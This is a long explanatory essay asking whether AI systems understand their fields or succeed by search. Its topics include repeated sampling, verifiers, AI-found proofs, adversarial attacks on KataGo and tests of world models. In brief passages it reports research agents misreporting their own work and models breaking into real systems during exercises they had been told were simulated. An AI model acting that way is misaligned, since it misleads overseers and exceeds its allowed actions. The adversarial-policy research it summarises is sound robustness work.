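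AlphaZero could search less because its neural network evaluated positions well. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each legal move and estimates how the game will end. The search starts with the moves with high probabilities and keeps returning to lines with good estimated outcomes, so it spends almost no time on moves that give away a queen for nothing.

But AlphaZero ran on four specialised chips, so examining fewer positions didn't necessarily mean doing less computation. It had also done a huge amount of searching before the match, in practice games produced by 5,000 chips. Its network trained on the results, in 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions (about 2.9 billion in all), and learned to judge positions quickly, including ones it had never seen.

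That makes AlphaZero more like EQUATION than LOOK-UP, though only within one game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. Even within one game, people have found serious flaws in the judgement of Go programs that beat professionals.

### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

A chess player has about 35 legal moves on a typical turn. Looking one move ahead means examining 35 positions, looking two moves ahead means 35 × 35 = 1,225, and looking d moves ahead means 35^d. If a computer becomes s times faster, the extra depth it can reach in the same time is

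extra moves = log(s) / log(35).

A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from in a typical position. If a program searches all of them, running it a thousand times faster lets it search about two moves deeper, one by each player. Running it a million times faster adds about four. Programs like Stockfish do better by skipping moves that can't affect their choice. At best, this cuts the number of moves to consider in each position from 35 to about six, the square root of 35, which doubles the extra depth. A typical game lasts about 80 moves, counting both sides, so the search still stops far short of the end.

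Deep Blue won because searching a few moves further than the opponent is a big advantage in chess, where many dangers are only a few moves away. In Go, which has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, a thousandfold speed-up lets a program search only 1.25 moves further, and programs in Deep Blue's style never came close to beating professionals.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Perfect play required about seven times as much computation each time the board grew by one row and one column. On a 9-by-9 board, a network reached perfect play after almost three hours of training on one graphics card. If the trend continued, the same card would need about 300 days for a 13-by-13 board and nearly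 100,000 years for a 19-by-19 one.

Jones also found that each tenfold increase in training computation could replace about a 15-fold increase in search during play, until the network needed almost no search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that play in Connect Four and Pentago also improves predictably with training.

Even the training might be a kind of search. Jones found that a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. The same would happen if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of computation and the highest number won. Jones suggested that each program might have a pool of strategies whose size depends on its computation, though he admitted that the similarity could be a coincidence. He also saw no sudden jumps in performance that might indicate a key insight, but a smooth average could hide many small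 ones. The tiny network that learned clock arithmetic improved abruptly when it found the rule, but a network that learned hundreds of rules at different times would seem to improve steadily.

### One chance in a hundred

Language models can search too, by attempting the same problem many times. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

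1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 tries and 99% in 500. A fast system that usually gets something wrong can therefore look very capable if it has time for 500 tries.

This works only if p isn't too close to zero. If p is one in a million, 500 tries have only about a 0.05% chance of producing a correct answer, and if p is zero, no number of tries will help. The system also needs a verifier, a procedure that reliably tells a correct answer from a wrong one, to choose among the 500 answers.

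*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested how much repeated tries help, using models that are now old. On a set of real software faults, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one try each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one try. Five tries by the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one try by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price.

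Weaker models gained even more. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems with one try and 57% with 10,000. That overstates its ability, because the researchers counted a try as successful whenever the final answer was right, and a model can guess an answer such as 4. But they also read 105 of a stronger model's correct solutions to easier problems, and over 90% used valid reasoning. On competitive programming problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely, every Pythia model they tested scored zero after 10,000 tries.

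Predicting from a few tries what many would achieve is also risky. Suppose a model tries each problem on a list once and solves 1% of them. If it has a 1% chance on every problem, 500 tries at each would solve almost the whole list. If it is certain to solve 1% of the problems and has no chance on the rest, more tries would solve no more of them. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows more generally that a test with n tries per problem can't by itself determine what more than n tries would achieve, however many problems it includes.

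Problems on real lists vary widely in difficulty, so progress tends to slow as only the hardest remain. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that, under mild assumptions, the unsolved share eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), where k is the number of tries and α depends on how many very hard problems there are. If α is 0.5, cutting the unsolved share to a tenth of its current level takes 100 times as many tries.

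### Where understanding saves time

Even a little more understanding can greatly reduce the number of tries a long task takes. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and a system has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million, so it needs about a million tries on average. If a better grasp of the subject raises the chance at each step to 90%, it needs about eight. The weaker system would have to work more than 100,000 times faster to find a solution in the same average time.

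The weaker system needs far fewer tries if a verifier can check each step separately. It can repeat each step until it succeeds, which takes two tries on average, so it finishes all 20 steps in about 40 tries. Checking each step helps it far more than any likely increase in speed would. However, the 20 steps have to be known in advance, and finding a good way to divide a problem may require more understanding than any single step.

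Developers can plan for this trade between understanding and repetition. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that if a model will make many tries at each problem, developers with a fixed budget do best to build a smaller model and train it for longer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which analyses a simplified mathematical model, finds that extra tries beat extra training only when the scoring of answers is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

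### Choosing among 10,000 answers

Producing a right answer is often easier than picking it out. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of mathematics problems with 100 tries at each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. But common methods of choosing one answer from those tries were right for only 40.5% of the problems with 100 tries and 41.4% with 10,000. One method took the answer that came up most often, which fails when the right answer is rare. Another used a second model to score the answers, and it often scored a wrong answer above the right one.

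More tries also don't make an imperfect check more reliable. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is right, and a check passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it passes 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones, so about 91% of the answers that pass are wrong. That percentage would be the same with a million answers.

Better models don't necessarily solve this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that stronger models' wrong answers pass fixed checks more often, presumably because they look more like right ones. Adding more AI judges can even make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges tend to miss the same errors, so a verifier's mistakes have to be independent of the ones it is supposed to catch.

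Even software tests, which seem objective, can be unreliable. Brown's team found that 11.3% of the software faults came with tests that could give different results for the same program. In the programming contest, 35 of 122 problems had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. Formal mathematics has much better verifiers, which may be one reason AI has advanced so quickly there.

### The mathematics of 2026

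When OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, a mathematician compared it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. The comparison was presumably about the event's historic importance, but it also raises the question of whether AI succeeds at mathematics as Deep Blue did at chess, by searching faster.

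On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of them with little human steering. Even with a single prompt, a model can test and abandon many ideas before it answers. These results are good evidence of wide ability, but much weaker evidence of how the model achieved it.

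The Jacobian conjecture is a better test, because we can estimate how hard a blind search would have been. It concerns maps that turn three numbers into three others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian measures how the map stretches or shrinks tiny volumes. If the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, two different inputs that are close enough together never give the same output. The conjecture was that any such map must be reversible as a whole, meaning that no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are.

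In July 2026, mathematicians learned of a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable. Its Jacobian is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place. The third of its formulas is

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

This formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), and it also gives 0 at (0, 0, −1/4) and at the other point. Each of the remaining formulas also takes the same value at all three points. Anyone who knows school algebra can check that the three points give the same output.

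Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, judged it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, he counted more than 1,300 coefficients that must cancel to zero for the Jacobian to be constant, but only 360 adjustable numbers in three general formulas of this size.

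Mathematicians later worked out a geometric explanation. Three different pairs of factors have the same product: (x − 1) and (x − 2)(x − 3), (x − 2) and (x − 1)(x − 3), and (x − 3) and (x − 1)(x − 2). But if you change one pair only slightly, you can still tell from the new product which factor was on its own, so the multiplication is reversible among nearby pairs. The counterexample is a rewritten form of this multiplication, restricted so that its inputs correspond to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao still has no fully satisfying explanation for why the restricted inputs correspond to that space.

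The explanation shows that the map has a structure, but not that Fable found the map by understanding that structure. Fable might instead have run a guided search among maps with some helpful symmetry. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation, and their own attempt accounts for which terms appear in the formulas but not for their coefficients. The result is strong evidence against blind search, but it doesn't settle whether Fable used guided search or understanding.

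We know more about the search behind a result that Anthropic announced in August 2026. The result concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. A research version of Claude raised the share proven to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model first explored 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 copies of itself, and wrote 31 million tokens in all.

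James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that this result seemed to provide one. The 650 failures are consistent with that, because a blind search through 650 possibilities would fail in number theory. The ideas must have been good enough for one in several hundred to work. Human mathematicians also fail many times before they succeed, though few could try 650 ideas on one problem so quickly.

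### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of computer-checked Lean code rather than a conventional paper. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks proofs, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

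HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis took about six weeks, while one independent checker accepted it in under 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. People still had to confirm that the code stated the real hypothesis, since a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. They confirmed that it did, and the proof is correct.

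The length is weak evidence of depth. Anthropic reports that Claude had earlier written 13 million lines of Lean to check Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had known how to prove since the 1990s. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes a post in which Alpöge admitted that his code was "full of garbage". *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that a team of mathematicians cut the code to about 76,000 lines within days. More than 99.5% of the original was therefore unnecessary, as one might expect if a fast system kept whatever passed the checker and never removed the excess.

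The remaining 76,000 lines are harder to explain as the result of search. Lean can check each step, which makes trial and error much easier, but it can't identify which intermediate results are worth proving. HeadTopics reports that the breakthrough came on 15 November from combining several mathematical methods, and that Claude suggested important ideas for doing so. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same claim to a whole family of related functions. A method that works for the whole family is less likely to depend on a coincidence in one case.

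Claude had help finding the proof. Lean rejected its mistakes, and Alpöge chose which directions to explore, although Claude had far surpassed him by the end. He doesn't yet understand all the arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. On an ability-based account, the proof is strong evidence that Claude understands this part of number theory at least as well as most experts. It is weaker evidence on a model-based account, because nobody has reported examining how Claude represents the subject internally.

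### What a proof gives besides certainty

The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof extremely likely to be correct but said no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Alessandro Maria Masullo released a rival proof hours later. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as a 900-page draft, written without AI, that mathematicians are still working through. By contrast, Masullo can explain what he was trying to do, but nobody yet knows whether his proof works.

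Many mathematicians want to know that a theorem is true and also understand why. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work on geometry, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. He discussed the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which relied on a computer to check a huge number of cases. He thought the controversy over the proof came mostly from people wanting to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

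A good proof can also supply tools for other problems. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If the 76,000 lines contain either, someone still has to find and explain it. Readers of an earlier AI-assisted paper by Alpöge had similar trouble. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine it was "so poorly written".

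But an unreadable proof doesn't show that whoever found it lacked understanding. Early in his career, Thurston proved theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians left the field. He understood the subject very well, but he thought they left partly because his papers gave too little of the background they needed to follow him.

Mathematicians could test Claude more fairly by changing one assumption in the theorem and asking which step of the proof would fail, or by posing a related problem that the same idea should solve. A system that had only found the proof by chance would have to start searching again.

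### Work that nobody can mark

If AI depends heavily on verifiers, it should do much worse on tasks that have none. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that this is happening, and describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them two and one out of six, according to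 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026).

The two agents in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* were fast enough to make many more attempts, but didn't recognise that they needed to. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent. They had dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day, on the basis of poor data, and never fundamentally changed course. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the paper later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

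Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written what they were judging and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. But other tests had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes nine agents that each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied the research directions and conditions. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

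AI agents sometimes fail even when they can check their results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently discovered. The agents could measure how well each idea worked, but their best method achieved only 15% of the gain from the human one. Each try takes a lot of expensive computing, so an agent can't run thousands of them and needs good early ideas. Lee, in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, suggests another cause. A model's settings stay fixed after training, so it may miss patterns in new data that a scientist, whose brain keeps changing as results come in, would gradually learn to notice.

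The best reply to Kapoor and his co-authors is that open-ended work can become verifiable. Until recently, only experts could check a long proof, and it could take them years. Lean now lets a computer do much of that checking, and engineers may build simulators, better tests or trained judges for other kinds of work. Developers can then train models against those checks, as they already do in mathematics and programming. Some researchers also think that a better harness would have fixed some of the problems in the two-paper study. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that take several hours. They still fail three quarters of its complex programming tasks for running models efficiently, so whether a computer can check a task is not a perfect guide to whether AI can do it.

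The reply is convincing for work that a machine can check quickly, but less so when the only reliable test is to try the idea in the world. A model can discard 650 bad ideas about prime numbers without harming anyone, but a café can try only one plan for Monday morning, and it may take months to find out whether a new menu has put off regular customers. If only 1% of an AI manager's plans are good, writing 500 of them quickly doesn't help unless it can also tell which one to use.

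## Can a system beat people in a field it does not understand?

KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, plays better than any professional. But in 2022 a strong amateur who knew one trick could beat it repeatedly, even after giving it a huge head start.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

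### A ring of stones

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's neural network on any position.

The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the strict scoring rules for computer Go put the adversary ahead. Under the scoring people normally use, KataGo would have been winning easily. The trick failed once KataGo searched even a little before each move. The researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule against early passing and started again.

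The second adversary found a more serious weakness. It begins by building a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones form a closed ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many opportunities to rescue its stones but plays elsewhere, and its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

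Wang and colleagues measured KataGo's search in visits, each of which extends the search by roughly one position. At 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits a move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to choose a move in five positions where it had one last chance to save itself, and it chose a losing move every time. Search can make up for a lot of crude judgement, but KataGo's network also guides its search, so a bad enough misjudgement can steer the search away from the moves that would reveal the mistake.

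The adversary plays Go very badly. It earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a novice on the research team beat it. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, by making it blunder rather than by playing Go well.

People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert amateur, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest bot on the server, a version of KataGo built by others. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since used the trick against several other top programs.

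### What practice games leave out

David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks it learned rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings, which are groups that loop back on themselves. Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, gives an example. To decide whether an eye is real, players look at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more, the eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually destroy it. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real.

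People also get this wrong at first, says Wu, KataGo's developer, but they usually pick up the idea after an explanation or a few examples. KataGo needs a great many examples, and rings almost never come up when it plays against itself. Its skill with ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough to make up for the missing practice. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later experiments, Wu lists some of the ways rings can differ. They can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with a big eye, a small one or none, and they can be in a race with another group to capture it first. Each combination can need a different response, so learning a few of them doesn't cover the rest.

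If understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, KataGo lacks a specific piece of that understanding. In Go, whether a group of stones lives depends on its eyes and the empty points around it, even when the group forms a ring. KataGo seems to have learned something that agrees with this principle in nearly every position that strong players reach.

### Three attempts at a repair

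Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the practice games from positions with rings. The second was to put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training. In each round, the copy trained against an adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved copy. The third was to use a different kind of neural network, because KataGo's worked outwards from neighbouring points and might have been learning rules that were too local. The team built a Go program on a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch to professional level.

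Each defence helped against the original adversary, but the researchers could then train a new one:

| Defence | Games won by a new adversary when the defender used 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three new adversaries still used rings. They changed the ring's size or the shape of the group inside it in ways that make little difference to a human player.

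The defences increased the computation needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, one new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. With enough examples, training might eventually make the weakness impractical to find.

Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating an earlier board then stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. KataGo's network receives as input which version of this rule is in force. But KataGo's developer found that changing the rule didn't change the network's predictions in these positions, so the network wasn't connecting the rule to the result of the game.

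More recent work has reduced the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that combining the two kinds of network cut the original adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. KataGo's developer, David Wu, told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more of them. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, since some unusual ring will always be missing from the training examples. In the summer of 2026, KataGo also released its own transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. The vision transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that transformers alone will fix KataGo's trouble with rings.

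KataGo is still strong at ordinary Go. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in Seoul, but he started each game with two extra stones. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro* says those stones are worth about 18 points and that Shin won the second game by 4.5. He won the third by 11.5, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), so KataGo won back part of his lead even in the games it lost. Shin had prepared for months and said he still couldn't be confident of beating it regularly with two stones. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had given an earlier version of KataGo nine extra stones.

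### An impossible Manhattan

Wang and colleagues found the problem with rings by training a program to beat KataGo. Researchers can also look for such gaps by testing whether a system has a world model, an internal representation that mirrors the structure of part of the world and guides the system's behavior.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan but gave them no map. Given a starting point and a destination, the models produced routes in which nearly every turn was legal. By the usual tests, they seemed to have learned the street layout.

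The researchers then checked whether the routes were consistent with each other. Two routes that end at the same junction should allow the same onward journeys, while for two that end at different junctions, some onward journey should be possible from only one of them. The models often failed both checks. The street map the researchers drew from the models' routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

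This mattered when a journey didn't go to plan. When the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred, the share of valid routes fell from almost 100% to about two thirds. At that rate, a journey of 40 turns has a 33% chance of at least one detour, so a single detour may have been enough to make most of the affected routes invalid.

A model trained on taxis wandering at random recovered much better than one trained on efficient routes. Efficient drivers never take most of the possible wrong turns, so their journeys contain little information about what lies beyond them. Strong Go players also avoid most bad positions. A system trained only on good performances may therefore learn least about the situations that follow a mistake.

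These were small models built for an experiment, and they didn't outperform people at anything. A real driverless taxi also has maps and sensors. But the experiment shows that a high score on routine cases can be misleading.

### Orbits without gravity

A second study applied the same idea to physics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the movements of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their orbits very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explains those orbits with one formula,

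F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the model had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it a little further to predict forces and looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. The formulas made no physical sense, and the model seemed to follow a different one for each sample of solar systems.

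They gave a similar task to three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. All three could recite Newton's law, but the forces they predicted didn't follow it either.

Predicting orbits doesn't require a theory of gravity, though. Kepler predicted them from the shapes of the planets' paths, long before Newton explained those shapes. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar model could learn either Kepler's approach or Newton's, depending on how it was trained. The model learned to fit an ellipse when it was given a long stretch of an orbit, but with only the last few positions it had to work out how the planet's motion was changing. In that case it developed an internal representation of the force. The first study therefore shows that a model can predict accurately without finding the deeper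 law, but it doesn't show that such models are incapable of finding it.

### Where researchers did find a model

The Othello network is the best-known positive result. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) edited the network's internal representation of the board, and its next move fitted the edited position even when no legal game could reach that position. The network could not have memorised a reply to such a position, so it must have been using its representation of the board.

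Vafa, Chen and colleagues also ran their consistency checks on Othello. A network trained on random legal games passed, while one trained on championship games failed, although both nearly always chose legal moves. As with the taxis, training on expert performances gave worse results. A good representation of the board can come from many small rules rather than one general rule. A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, found that an Othello network seems to work out the board this way, with each rule covering a few squares.

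The tiny network that learned clock arithmetic did find a general rule, based on turns around a circle. To choose an answer, it gives every candidate c a score that depends on

cos(w × (a + b − c)),

where a and b are the numbers to add and w is the size of one step around the circle. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With 113 numbers on the circle, a candidate that is wrong by one still scores 0.998. If the network also uses steps 40 times as large, the same candidate scores about −0.61 on those, which is why it helps to add up the scores for several step sizes, or frequencies.

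Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* that the network relies on this method. Removing the few frequencies used in the calculation left the network unable to add, while removing the others slightly improved its results. The method developed gradually while the network still scored poorly on new sums, and those scores jumped only when the memorised answers faded.

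There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, so anyone can check them all and be certain that the network has no weakness like KataGo's with rings. Go has about 10^172 possible positions. In a field that large, a record of success can't rule out gaps, so evidence about how the system works becomes much more valuable.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Language models raise a different problem, because they can both describe a subject and perform in it. If a student can define a haiku, a teacher usually assumes the student can recognise one. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same assumption holds for AI in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

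Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to pick out examples of the concept, write some and edit others. The average failure score was 0.40 for writing, 0.40 for editing and 0.55 for picking out examples. The 0.55 is on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, so it corresponds to a wrong answer about 28% of the time.

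In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, it said no. A person who could explain the scheme and hear the mistake would normally have avoided it.

Students also recite definitions they can't apply, so this gap isn't unique to machines. It is more unusual that GPT-4o had the information it needed to catch its own mistake and didn't use it. Newer models have replaced all seven, and models that check their work before answering should make fewer such mistakes, so the figures are a poor guide to error rates in 2026. The experiment is still a good reason not to accept a fluent definition as proof of understanding.

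A right answer can be misleading too. ConceptARC is a set of 480 visual puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) asked models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule for each puzzle as well as produce the answer.

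When the grids were written out as numbers, o3 solved about three quarters of the puzzles, roughly as many as people did. But its rules missed the intended concept much more often than people's rules. Some depended on the values of the numbers that stood for the colours, which had no meaning in the puzzle. A rule like this can fit every example and still fail when someone swaps two colours.

With images, the models solved far fewer puzzles, but they often stated the right rule and then applied it badly. Accuracy alone would therefore have overstated their ability on text and understated it on images. The stated rules are also imperfect evidence, since a model may not have used the rule it described. An unintended rule isn't always worse, because it may be another pattern that fits. To find out, researchers would need new puzzles on which the two rules give different answers. These models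 are all now out of date, and newer tests such as ARC-AGI-3 replace the fixed puzzles with unfamiliar games.

### People have gaps too

These failures don't show a complete lack of understanding, because people make similar mistakes. In 1980 the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked students what happens to a ball that shoots out of a curved tube lying flat on a table. Many drew a path that kept curving, although the ball goes straight. Most of those students could presumably throw and catch. Like the model that predicted orbits, they could anticipate movements despite getting the causes wrong.

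People's mental maps can also describe impossible spaces. In *Wormholes in Virtual Space* (Warren et al., 2017), volunteers explored a virtual maze with hidden "wormholes" that carried them instantly from one place to another. No flat map could fit what they experienced, but they learned to find their way around, and most didn't notice anything wrong with the space.

So an impossible map isn't enough to show that someone doesn't understand a place. The taxi models' more serious failure was that detours ruined their routes. A person who has to leave a familiar street may take a poor route but usually reaches the destination.

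This suggests a way to tell a blind spot from a lack of understanding. A system with a blind spot has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it, and a hint, more time or a couple of examples will usually fix that. If the system lacks the understanding, a correction fixes one case but leaves it just as likely to fail on the next variation. Someone who sees two equal lines as different lengths has a blind spot, and can measure the lines and stop trusting the impression. GPT-4o's bad rhyme is closer to a blind spot too, since one question was enough to get the right judgement.

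KataGo lacks an understanding of when rings live and die, rather than just overlooking them occasionally. A billion visits of search didn't help in the positions that the researchers tested, and after training on some rings, it was still vulnerable to others that people find no harder. This may be because KataGo's settings stay fixed during a game, so it can't learn from a hint as a person does, but that explanation doesn't make it any better at handling the next ring.

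If understanding is judged by ability, KataGo understands most of Go better than anyone alive. Crude tricks alone could hardly produce such strong play in so many unfamiliar positions, so it would be wrong to conclude that KataGo doesn't understand the game. A system can beat people in a field while lacking some understanding that a beginner could acquire in an afternoon, but the evidence from Go doesn't show that it could do so with no understanding of the field at all.

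How much such a gap matters depends on who chooses the situations. Rings are so rare in ordinary games that KataGo's failure to understand them does it almost no harm, but an opponent who knows about this weakness can create one in nearly every game. The weakness was hard to find. Professionals and enthusiasts studied KataGo's play for years after its release in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues could tell, nobody had exploited the weakness until their team trained a machine to look for it.

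## How well do the strongest models grasp unfamiliar situations?

It is harder to find situations that are unfamiliar to large language models than to KataGo, because the models have read about so much. In 2026, one group of researchers invented games that no model could have seen, and another gave models its own office work. An unplanned test occurred when models broke into real computer systems during exercises they had been told were simulated.

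The games and office work test understanding in the ability-based sense by comparing how models and competent people handle new cases. The break-ins are harder to interpret because the models may have grasped more about their situation than their actions suggest.

### Learning as the measure

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that tests of skill measure the wrong thing, because a system can become highly skilled through enormous amounts of practice. In 2019 he proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one has played ten hands and the other ten thousand. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the one who played only ten hands is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. AlphaZero, which trained on about 2.9 billion chess positions, looks much less intelligent by this standard than its match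 results suggest.

Learning speed and understanding are different, since an old engineer who is slow to pick up anything new may understand bridges far better than a gifted student. But human-level understanding has to be reliable in new cases, and a system that needs thousands of examples of each new kind of case will often fail before it has seen enough of them, as KataGo did.

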